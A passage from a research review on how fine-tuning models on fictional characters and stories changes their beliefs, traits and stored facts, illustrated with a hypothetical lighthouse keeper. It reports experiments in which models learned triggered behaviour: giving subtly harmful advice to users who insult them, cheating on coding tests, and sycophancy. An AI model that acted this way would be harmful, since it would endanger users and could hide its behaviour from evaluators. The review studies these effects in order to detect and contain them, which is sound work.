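It's also uncertain whether the scale measures truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The era's beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, far above the average false statement. The false claims that the personas rejected started at almost the same level. Both kinds of statement are errors that sound plausible, and a probe trained on simple facts might give them middling scores for that reason alone.

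Earlier work by Slocum and colleagues gives another reason for caution. When they put a false claim in a model's prompt, a standard truth probe usually scored the claim as true, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Similarly, the Lovelace model trained on 7,049 examples moved 0.17 on the scale but defended almost nothing.

The truth probe detects more than what the character would say. The team trained a separate probe to distinguish false claims a persona would accept from those it would reject, which was right 95.2 per cent of the time. The pattern this second probe used was almost unrelated to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003, where 0 means no relation). A model can evidently represent "Darwin would agree" and "this is true" separately. Probe scores were weakly related to behaviour. After SFT, the models defended about 7 per cent of the statements that scored one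 standard deviation below average and about 27 per cent of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

### Marta's scurvy under each method

If the model were only prompted to play Marta, she would say that sea air causes scurvy because the prompt attributes that belief to her. The model's knowledge about vitamin C would be unchanged, and she would probably give up the claim quickly if a player objected. Sutradhar and Roger found that even when an unmodified model went along with a false statement in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source.

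Examples from the lighthouse keeper's life would be a poor choice. Such examples worked for famous people because the model could recognise the person and fill in the rest, but it could not infer what the lighthouse keeper believes about scurvy unless one of the examples mentioned it.

SFT on 300 of Marta's answers would give her a strong voice, but a developer who wants her to hold the scurvy belief has to write it into some of them. Even then, if she behaved like the average historical persona, she would stand by the belief about one time in seven. Asked how to keep a crew healthy, she would advise sailors to stay out of the wind about a third of the time, and would otherwise recommend lemons or avoid committing herself. This is reassuring for the model's general reliability, but it is a poor portrayal of Marta if she is supposed to be stubborn. The developer could add training conversations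 in which visitors argue with her and she refuses to change her mind. Nobody has tested whether this would teach the model only her manner or also strengthen the belief.

Open Character Training would probably give the developer the Marta who argues back. She would keep blaming sea air for scurvy, plan voyages accordingly, and perhaps deny that vitamin C has anything to do with it. But the same training may also make the model treat her error as more likely to be true. The method was designed to work even without a persona prompt, so Marta may appear when nobody has asked for her.

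### Why documents plant beliefs more easily

Synthetic document fine-tuning made Llama 3.3 70B defend a false election result with invented details, while 300 answers in Darwin's voice left the same model ready to give up the aether. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | In-character SFT | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Answers to questions | Articles, textbooks and other documents |
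| Amount | 300 short answers about a whole life | 40,000 documents about one claim |
| Who makes the claim | The character | Many apparently independent writers |
| Prompt during the tests | Persona prompt on | No persona |

Format alone can't be the reason. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which an ordinary assistant presented a false claim as fact, for example by telling someone planning a course for apprentice chefs that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. These conversations planted beliefs as effectively as documents did when every token counted towards the loss, but less effectively when only the assistant's answers counted, as is usual in SFT.

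The amount of text must matter, since 300 answers of around 80 words each total about 24,000 words, a tiny fraction of the documents' length. But the Lovelace models trained on 13 to 23 times as many answers as the main SFT models and defended even less. They also trained with much smaller steps and for one pass instead of three, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

The most likely remaining explanation is whether the text is written in a character's voice. This is an inference, because no experiment has varied the voice while holding everything else constant. When Darwin's reply says the aether exists, the model can predict the sentence from what it knows about Darwin, so training doesn't need to change what the model treats as true. A textbook has no character the model could attribute the error to, so the easiest way to make its sentences likely may be to change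 what the model treats as true. Slocum and colleagues' result with the instruction to pretend fits this account, since giving false answers in an announced role did not lead the model to believe them.

The kind of claim probably matters too. Models have read many explanations of why the aether theory is wrong, and it was also hard to plant claims that contradict well-established knowledge by training on documents. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same claim, such as the one about scurvy, using the same amount of text. The claim would come from Marta in one set and from encyclopedias in the other.

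### Documents that report a character's belief

The sentence "Marta thinks that sea air causes scurvy" falls between these cases. It is declarative text about the world, but it reports a belief. The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) describes experiments with very similar text. For each false belief, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds the belief and that the belief is false. One such belief was that a certain enzyme complex works without lipoic acid.

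The model learned from the documents that Qwen models make this mistake, and it could explain this whatever name its prompt gave it. Whether it made the mistake itself depended on the prompt. In one pair of answers chosen to show the contrast, it said that the complex doesn't need lipoic acid when the prompt called the model Qwen, and correctly said that the complex does need it when the prompt called the model Claude. It gave the false answer most often when the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3. When the researchers put some of the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, the model could report the belief but did not adopt it.

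This is close to what Marta's developer wants, because the model can state the error in character and recognise it as an error otherwise. But the separation was imperfect. Even as Qwen, the model adopted the harmless beliefs only some of the time, and harmful ones much less often. It repeated the famous misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the name Claude as under Qwen.

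The model was also poor at hiding knowledge that its character should lack. The researchers taught it about events in 2025 and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. When they asked about those events, it cited the cutoff and declined to answer 17 per cent of the time while role-playing Qwen3, and 5 per cent of the time with the simple Qwen prompt. A model playing Marta might likewise answer a question about vitamin C that she shouldn't understand.

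The comparison with Marta has limits. Qwen3 is the model's usual identity, so the model has to role-play much less when prompted as Qwen3 than it would as Marta. The documents also included explicit statements that the belief was false, which Marta's summary lacks. A developer can remove this second difference by writing "Marta wrongly thinks that sea air causes scurvy; the real cause is a lack of vitamin C" in every version of the summary, and including the unqualified claim only in Marta's replies.

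## How a character's traits reach the ordinary assistant

When a story introduces a false belief with "Marta wrongly thinks", the model gets the correct answer along with hers. A developer can't do the same for her manner, tastes and habits, because they are neither true nor false. If Marta is curt with visitors, hates paperwork and gives bad directions to anyone who insults her, an assistant could pick up all three traits and still answer every question about Oslo and scurvy correctly.

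### Training on stories about people

The most direct evidence comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained two chat models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on thousands of short stories about people, then tested the models in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

A language model wrote a dialogue in which one person asked another for help with an everyday matter, then added narration around it. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant replied with the full story, usually 500 to 1,000 words long. The loss covered only the reply, and the user's request never mentioned the behaviour being studied. The characters' names, looks and situations varied between stories, but the type of character stayed the same.

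In the first experiment, some of the helpers in the stories gave good advice until the other person insulted them, then stayed calm and friendly while giving subtly harmful advice. In the remaining stories, nobody was rude and the advice stayed good. The team trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories each, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained harmful advice. Another language model then played the user in 12 new scenarios, including an insulin dose and a circuit breaker that kept tripping. Each trained model had 720 polite conversations and 720 in which the user insulted the assistant once.

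When 100 of the training stories (1.7 per cent) were harmful, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. The original GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 0.3 per cent of the rude conversations, and the copy trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent. Kimi-K2.6 started from a higher base of 2.6 per cent and reached 18.6 per cent with 100 harmful stories and 59.9 per cent with 2,000.

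In some of these cases, the assistant may have taken back sound advice because an angry user seemed to have rejected it. To rule this out, the team wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions an eight-month-old son among other personal details, and later asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal. Honey is the unsafe option because it can give infants botulism. After an insult about its dull writing, the GPT-4.1 copy trained with 100 harmful stories almost never recommended the unsafe option in any of the four scenarios. The copy trained with 2,000 did so between 8.4 and 64.4 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario. For GPT-4.1, the effect is well supported, but the claim that 100 stories are enough is less secure. Kimi-K2.6 did recommend the unsafe option after training with 100 stories, 3.2 to 21.5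 per cent of the time.

### A preference that nobody states

The second experiment used a trait that the characters never put into words. Helpers gave competent advice to people who needed help with spreadsheets or were going through a loss or an illness, and the narration hinted at how the helpers felt about the task. One helper reached for the keyboard before looking away from the person who had asked, and another's fingers paused mid-keystroke. Two language models screened the stories, and the team discarded any in which the narration stated a preference outright.

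The team trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind, then asked it which of two tasks it would rather do. The figures are the average probability, in per cent, that the model chose the first kind of task. Helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets also seemed to dislike emotional support, and vice versa.

| Stories used for training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting media |
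|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 38 |
| Neutral narration | 43 | 36 |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66 | 61 |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16 | 32 |

No story mentioned logic puzzles or romance novels, so the model had learned something broader than an attitude to spreadsheets. The gap was wider in a second version with Latin and botany, where the model chose Latin 81 per cent of the time after stories whose helpers seemed to like it and 22 per cent of the time when they seemed to dislike it.

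These preferences come from forced-choice questions, and the team did not check whether a model that avoids spreadsheets also does worse work on them. GPT-4.1 moved substantially away from spreadsheets after training on the neutral stories too. A developer who sees the assistant's preferences change after training on Marta's story therefore needs a comparison model, trained on similar stories about someone else, to attribute the change to Marta.

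A bare plot summary has little room for actions that reveal a character's traits. A novel, or a summary that a developer has expanded into scenes, might show a character named Marta pushing the logbook away every evening. These repeated scenes give the model much more evidence that she dislikes paperwork than the single sentence "Marta hates paperwork", but a search for stated opinions would miss them.

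### Bees, crows and the affinity effect

A story usually has several characters, and the team wanted to know which of them the assistant comes to resemble. To trace this, they gave two types of character different meaningless habits. When told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters began talking about crows. An assistant that brings up bees after a user says "don't make any edits" has almost certainly taken the habit from the helpful characters.

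Each training set had 8,000 stories, half for each type of character, and each character's habit appeared in half of its stories. The team repeated every experiment with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn. Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. It also showed the helpful character's habit more often than those of a sarcastic helper, a saboteur, an equal who both asks and answers questions, and a polite person seeking help. The gap was smallest for the person seeking help, at about 30 per cent against 20.

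*Story Imprinting* uses the term "affinity effect" for the assistant's tendency to take more from characters who resemble it. The model still learns the habit of the character it resembles less. When the team used a system prompt to make the trained model dismissive, it talked mainly about crows. In another version, the rival character was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the team added these features to the system prompt one by one, that character's tracer generally became more frequent and the ordinary helper's became rarer.

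Resemblance can depend on surprising details. In a further experiment, the two types of helper differed only in the university named on their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. The team left the name blank while writing the stories and filled it in last, so nothing else could vary with it. GPT-4.1 picked up the tracer of helpers from prestigious universities such as Yale and Cambridge in 49.6 per cent of conversations, and that of helpers from less prestigious ones in 21.7 per cent. Perhaps the assistant resembles graduates of prestigious universities because it is an expert on many technical subjects.

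Opinions carried over in the same way. Some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. When the prestigious names went to the first group, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent when the names were assigned at random and 21.1 per cent when they were reversed. So the assistant can adopt the views of a character who resembles it, even when the training set contains as many arguments for the opposing view.

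### The same stories as plain documents

In all these experiments, the assistant told the stories, which might by itself have linked the characters to the assistant. Continued training on summaries doesn't present the text as the assistant's. In a closer test, described in an appendix to *Story Imprinting*, the team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a model with no assistant persona yet, directly on the stories about rival characters, without a user request or chat format.

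A base model needs a prompt to behave like a particular character, so the team began each test conversation with sample dialogues featuring either a helpful and honest AI assistant or Fred, an irritable man who would rather be watching television. In all five pairings, the assistant produced the helpful character's tracer more often than the other character's. Fred produced the dismissive and sarcastic characters' tracers more often than those of the helpful characters paired with them, but he produced the helper's tracer more often than that of the equal or the person seeking help.

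Stories therefore do not need to be in chat format for a character's trait to reach the assistant. However, the rate stayed below 10 per cent for every pairing when the trigger came in the user's first message, and transfer was substantially weaker when the team diluted the stories with pretraining-like text. Simple triggered habits persisted when the team mixed story training with ordinary chatbot conversations, so dilution is only a partial defence. A finished chat model might also respond differently, because its assistant persona is already in place before it is trained on the stories.

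The largest difference from Marta's case is that every story named new people, so the model could not associate the bees with anyone in particular and had to associate them with helpful people in general. Marta's name would appear in every version of her summary, so the model could associate her behaviour with her alone. This should reduce how much her behaviour spreads to the assistant, though no experiment has tested this.

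### Old bird names and the number of states

Narrower training can also change what the assistant states as fact, not only its manner. Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said there were 38 US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889 (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*).

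The bird names say nothing about the United States, so the training taught the model no false fact about it. Marks and colleagues explain the result through the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and each new example is evidence about who this assistant is. In symbols, the model's confidence in a persona changes roughly as

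$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{question}_i, \text{persona})$$

Suppose the odds that the assistant is a 19th-century speaker start at one to a million, and that such a speaker is ten times as likely as a modern one to use each old name (these numbers are invented). After six independent names, the odds are even. The model then predicts what such a person would say about everything else, including the number of states. It probably retains the modern answer, because nothing in the training contradicted it.

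An assistant may learn to give a wrong answer even if no factual error in its training set would lead to it. If Marta's replies use the vocabulary of an 1850s lighthouse keeper, and the developer trains the assistant to give them without any prompt naming her, the assistant may start answering like someone of that period. When asked about scurvy, it could then fail to mention vitamin C, because nobody in the 1850s knew about vitamins. This could happen even if the developer had removed every reference to scurvy from the training set.

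Many other sets of ordinary-looking examples can have the same effect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for training sets of about 150 questions and answers that would induce one of eight behaviours, including responding as if in the 19th century. Using a small Qwen model, they found more than 500 sets for each behaviour. Of the sets for the 19th-century persona, 85 per cent also made that persona more common in all five of the other models they tried. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read a sample of sets covering all eight behaviours and tried to name a behaviour each set induced. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

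The team searched for sets that work, so these numbers don't indicate how often ordinary character material has such effects. The behaviours were often infrequent even after training, and some did not return when the team trained on the same set again. Still, reading Marta's replies closely is evidently a poor way to predict how training on them will change the assistant. Testing them in a prompt may not work either. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt, with no training, can bring out some personas in unrelated answers, but that this fails for the bird names.

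The stories about bees are harder to explain this way. The old bird names are evidence about the assistant because they appear in its own answers. The bee stories are about two other people, so they aren't evidence about the assistant, and no familiar type of person talks about bees whenever someone forbids something. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model matches internal states instead. In the stories, a helpful character talks about bees after hearing "don't". When a helpful assistant receives the same word in a chat, the model's activations are similar enough to make the same continuation likely. This would also explain the affinity effect, because a dismissive character's state before the trigger is less like the assistant's.

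Training on statements about a persona can have a different effect. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had trained on no German replies. A summary stating that Marta is curt is a similar kind of text, so the model should be curt mainly when someone asks it to respond as Marta.

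### When a trait leaves the prompt it came with

A developer who trains on Marta's replies would normally put "You are Marta" in front of them, but this may not keep her traits out of the ordinary assistant's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to an optional personality called "Nerdy". During reinforcement learning, the system that scored answers for nerdiness tended to give higher scores to those with creature metaphors. It scored only answers given under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures became more common in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt.

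The habit still appeared mostly in Nerdy answers, which made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and it used those words more than its predecessor did. If a studio reuses a Marta model's output to train its next assistant, that assistant could pick up Marta's habits in the same way.

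Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to work out when a habit stays with its prompt. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users too readily, or cheating on coding tests. They did this under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models, and measured how narrowly each behaviour had been learned:

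$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average of } B(\text{other prompts})$$

B is how strongly the behaviour appears under a prompt, usually as a percentage of answers. A large Δ means the behaviour is mostly confined to the training prompt. Before training, the team also measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal activations away from those of the default assistant, averaged over 10,000 web texts. Prompts that shifted them further generally led to narrower learning, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

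Zhao and colleagues infer that the default persona has some influence under every prompt. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" changes this shared persona, so the behaviour appears under every prompt. Training under a prompt for a very different character mostly changes something specific to that prompt. To test this, they first trained the model to give the same responses on ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it gives as the default assistant. When they taught the model to cheat under the mentor prompt, Δ fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the cheating was no longer tied to that prompt.

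They also found a way to confine a behaviour. While the model trains under one prompt, an extra term in the loss keeps its answers under the default prompt close to those of the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid \text{default}) \,\|\, p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid \text{default})\big)$$

These figures are the percentages of answers that mention a goblin when goblins are taught under "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt from which they would otherwise spread widely. Replay drops the extra term and instead mixes in the original model's own answers to unprompted questions.

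| Model and method | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra loss term | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra loss term | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7 | 5.4 |

Replay needs no special software and worked as well as the extra term on this task. It is similar to what kept false facts limited to their tag in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, where ordinary conversations used the original model's answers. The two results are good reason to include such conversations in any training on Marta's replies. However, Zhao and colleagues varied only system prompts, so it is unclear whether the same rule holds for documents, where the only sign of context is the story itself.

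### From one subject to another

Zhao and colleagues followed behaviours from prompt to prompt. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, followed them from subject to subject. They trained five models from several families on answers that were unsafe or sycophantic (flattering and too ready to agree) in one field, such as medicine, and counted the same behaviour in others, such as home repairs. The two rates were closely related:

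$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so that the points fall on a straight line. With the invented values α = −1 and β = 0.6, a trait that appears in 50 per cent of answers on the training subject would appear in 16 per cent of answers elsewhere, and one that appears in 90 per cent on the training subject would appear in 41 per cent elsewhere. The larger β is, the more steeply the rate elsewhere rises as the trait becomes more common on the training subject.

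For each pair of subjects, different models and training settings fell near the same line. Using a LoRA adapter, changing its rank, or penalising large weights barely altered the slope. These choices reduced the trait's spread to other subjects mainly because the model learned the trait less well. A small adapter therefore won't teach the model Marta's traits in scenes at the lighthouse while keeping them out of a conversation about tax.

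Choosing which layers to train helped with unsafe advice. For medicine and home repairs, updating only the last three layers gave a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three. Sycophancy, however, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the team trained. Curtness seems more like sycophancy than unsafe advice, since it is a way of treating people and isn't tied to a subject. If so, training only the later layers would not keep it from spreading to new subjects, but this is a guess from two traits, neither of which came from a fictional character.

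### Trained characters fade in agent tasks

Some evidence, however, suggests that a trained persona shows less clearly when a model uses tools than when it chats. An informal experiment posted online in May 2026 used the published models from Open Character Training, a method that builds a persona through preference training and text the model writes itself. The experiment covered ten personas, such as sarcastic and poetic, in three small models. A classifier identified the intended persona from chat replies with an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.94. When the same models had tools and a task that ended in sending an email, the score on the email text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

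The classifier was trained on chat replies, which could explain part of the drop. But much more of the character showed when the experimenter asked for an email draft without the tools and the multi-step task, so most of the drop seems to come from the agent setting. The classifier still recognized the personas at well above the chance rate of about 0.09, and it recognized some much more reliably than others.

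A character that a developer has deliberately trained into a model can thus weaken when the task doesn't look like a chat. This is somewhat reassuring for a company whose assistant mostly runs tools, but an assistant that shows no unwanted traits on agent tasks may still show them in conversation. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on traits that a model picked up by accident from stories.

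### Which of Marta's traits would spread

Training on one plain summary should pass very little of Marta's character on to the ordinary assistant, because the summary attributes each trait to her by name and contains no scenes of her responding to what a visitor does. If the assistant does change, the cause is more likely a general effect of training on stories than anything specific to Marta.

Hundreds of rewritings are riskier, especially if they include scenes with dialogue. The assistant is then most likely to pick up Marta's habits if she is helpful. If she patiently guides sailors into harbour but gives false bearings to anyone who insults her, she resembles the helpers in the first *Story Imprinting* experiment. The assistant could learn to mislead rude users while remaining polite and accurate with everyone else, and a developer who tests only with polite questions would not find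 out. If Marta is curt from the first page, she resembles the assistant less, so her other quirks should carry over less often. However, most of the affinity experiments included a helpful rival, which a story about Marta alone might lack. When the team instead paired dismissive, sarcastic and sabotaging characters with one another, the dismissive character's habit generally carried over least, but they trained only one model for each version of that test.

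Minor characters deserve the same attention. A courteous, Cambridge-educated harbour doctor who appears in a few scenes and answers everyone's questions may influence the assistant more than the heroine does. If he shares her theory about sea air, the developer has more reason to worry about his lines than hers.

Training on Marta's replies without a prompt that names her would be the riskiest choice. Each reply is then direct evidence about who the assistant is, and her curtness, her period vocabulary and the general knowledge of her time could all appear in answers about spreadsheets. If "You are Marta" precedes every reply, her difference from the default assistant becomes an advantage, because a suspicious recluse's traits should stay within the role better than a cheerful guide's. A developer who makes her a friendly helper so the game is more pleasant may make her traits harder to contain.

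Marta's manner is more likely to spread to the ordinary assistant than her name or her lighthouse. A model trained on a few facts about a famous person can identify that person and take on the rest of their identity. But Marta doesn't appear in its earlier training data, so it can only infer a type, such as an elderly keeper on the Norwegian coast in the age of sail. Tests of the assistant should therefore check for traits of that type as well as Marta's own, using undated questions about medicine, ships and countries whose correct answers have changed since her time.

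## What happens to the true facts the model already knew

If an assistant stops mentioning vitamin C after training on Marta's replies, it may only have learned to talk like someone from the 1850s, or the training may have damaged its knowledge of the fact. In the second case, restoring the assistant's usual voice won't bring the fact back. Researchers have measured this damage in several settings, and it ranges from almost none to the loss of nearly nine facts in ten.

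These experiments trained models on quiz questions, invented news reports, encyclopedia articles and web pages, not on stories about a character. They still cover three parts of Marta's case: facts about things that don't exist, a statement that contradicts something true, and a chat model trained on plain prose.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose an assistant used to name vitamin C when asked about scurvy and now gives a different answer. The fact may still be in the weights even though the question no longer retrieves it, in which case the model might still pick vitamin C from a list. Or training may have overwritten the fact, so that the model gives the wrong answer however the user asks.

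Training can also make a model guess about things it never learned, which can look like losing facts it had learned. Before training, a model asked who keeps an obscure lighthouse might have answered "I don't know." After training on thousands of examples that all supply an answer, it might guess a name.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, report what looks like a model losing access to facts it knew. They trained a small model only on questions that it could already answer reliably. Its accuracy on other facts, which it knew only weakly, then fell from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent. The training contained no new facts that could have overwritten the old ones. The team suggests that practice at easy recall made the facts that were harder to recall less accessible.

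In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models with 44 million weights from scratch on invented biographies, much as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. As soon as the models began to learn facts about particular people, they also made overconfident guesses about people who had never appeared in the training text. Further training on new people rapidly corrupted what the models had stored about the old ones. The damage was in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that hold many of its links between names and facts.

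These models were tiny and had no other knowledge, so the damage may not happen as quickly in a modern assistant. The guessing may happen in other models too. Sutradhar and Roger's model, trained on documents about one false fact, also became more likely to accept unrelated invented things as real.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues first tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B's existing knowledge with four types of question, including which country a place is in and what a country's capital is. They asked each question 20 times, with different sample questions before it, and counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held back other known facts for testing.

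During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format and answered 93 per cent of the test questions correctly. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its score fell to 78 per cent. A model trained in the same way without the unknown facts finished at 96 per cent. So the unknown facts caused the drop, rather than the fine-tuning itself, even though they were true and separate from the facts in the test.

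Half of the training examples were 8,000 facts that the model already knew, and it still answered 99 per cent of those correctly at the end of training. But replaying them did not preserve other facts of the same kind, which shows a limit of replay.

The larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, lost less. They finished at about 85 per cent, compared with 95 to 97 per cent when the training contained no new facts. Both lost more of the facts they had previously answered correctly in only some of the trials. Llama's accuracy on these facts fell from 63 to 45 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 68 to 49 per cent.

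This makes famous facts a poor test of forgetting for Marta's developer. An assistant will probably still give the correct capital of Sweden after training. It is more likely to lose the year a real Norwegian lighthouse was first lit, which it may have recalled unreliably even before training.

### How an invented town can disturb a real one

A model might lose old facts because it has learned to guess, because it has run out of capacity, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. To tell these causes apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. They built some names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for the others. The questions and countries were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in each case.

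Training on a million new places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points when the new places had realistic names and by about 4 when they had codes for names. Both sets contained the same number of facts and trained the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, so neither limited capacity nor a learned tendency to guess can explain the difference.

The team also tried names that were part realistic and part code, this time with 10,000 places. Accuracy on real places fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. Before training, the team had measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled that of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity rose in the same order as the accuracy losses, from 0.45 for codes to 0.71 for realistic names.

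They explain this by treating the model's knowledge as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. When the model takes a training step on a new fact, the score of a possible answer y for some older subject changes by

$$\delta = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \rho$$

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the network's directions for the answer y and the new fact's answer a, and ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions. Together these determine how strongly the step pushes towards y. The overlap ρ, which measures how similar the new subject's representation is to the old one's, determines how much of that push affects the old fact.

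Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 5, a number chosen for illustration. At an overlap of 0.71, it also raises Greece's score for Milan by about 3.6. If Italy was ahead by only 3, the model now places Milan in Greece. At an overlap of 0.45, Greece's score for Milan rises by only about 2.3, so Italy stays ahead.

Thousands of new facts push in different directions and partly cancel out. The chance that the model forgets an old fact is then roughly

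$$\Pr(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{M\,\overline{\rho^2}/d}}\right)$$

The function g falls as the fraction in brackets grows. Here m is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, M is the number of new facts, the term with the bar is the average squared overlap, and d is the number of dimensions in each representation. A small lead makes forgetting more likely, which fits the heavier losses among shaky facts. The formula predicts which conditions do more damage, but not how much damage they do.

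The disturbance grows with the square root of M, the number of new facts, so 50 new facts would cause about a fourteenth of the disturbance that 10,000 would, if everything else stayed the same. A short story has perhaps 50 invented facts, so this kind of interference should be slight. It could add up for a studio that trains hundreds of characters into the same weights. Stranger names would reduce the overlap, but a story set in Norway needs names that sound real, such as Skarv and Velin.

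### Protecting old facts during training

Since the damage comes from similar facts pushing on each other's answers, Kaplan and colleagues tried to hold those answers still. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained on both known and unknown facts with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

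The KL term penalises the model when its predictions drift from those of the saved copy. The term's weight λ was 1, and the temperature τ, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the comparison, was 0.5. The team calls the method self-distillation. Unlike the teacher in Penman's distillation, the copy has no document in its prompt and is used only to preserve what the model already predicts.

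The table compares the methods on the small model, with all figures in per cent.

| Method | Old facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without new facts | 95.8 | – |

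The model kept only about five more old facts in every hundred with the LoRA adapter than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the adapter does little to protect them while it is switched on.

Training only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, preserved the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That could suit a developer who wants to train the model to write in Marta's voice and put her story in the prompt, but this experiment didn't test training a voice.

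Self-distillation gave nearly the best of both. Its benefit came from the tokens to which the saved copy gave high probability. Comparing only the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens did not help.

The team repeated the comparison using 15,000 general instructions and answers that mentioned facts only in passing. Accuracy on known facts fell from a peak of 87 per cent to 80 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 85 with self-distillation, while the quality of the model's answers stayed about the same. So SFT on conversation, including conversation in Marta's voice, could probably make the model lose some knowledge even if it isn't meant to teach any.

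The self-distillation experiment used new facts for which the model had no earlier answer, but in Marta's case the model already has one. After the words "The capital of Norway is", the saved copy predicts Oslo and the summary continues with Bergen, so the two parts of the loss push the model toward different answers. The penalty should help to keep "Bergen" out of the assistant's answers, but it may also stop the model from learning what the story says. A developer could avoid this by putting the story in the copy's prompt for those passages and leaving it out for everything else. This would combine self-distillation with Penman's method, and nobody seems to have tested the combination.

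### When the new fact contradicts an old one

The most alarming result on contradictions comes from Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*. They first trained a model on 2,000 simple facts, such as a person's mother tongue. Then they trained it on 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing. In a separate test, they went a step further and taught it statements that contradicted some of those 1,000. After each kind of update, they checked the original 2,000 facts, which had nothing to do with either. These are the results for GPT-2 small with ordinary fine-tuning:

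| Facts in the update | Unrelated facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new, no contradiction | about 93 |
| 10 contradicting | 10.7 |
| 100 contradicting | 23.8 |
| 1,000 contradicting | 18.2 |

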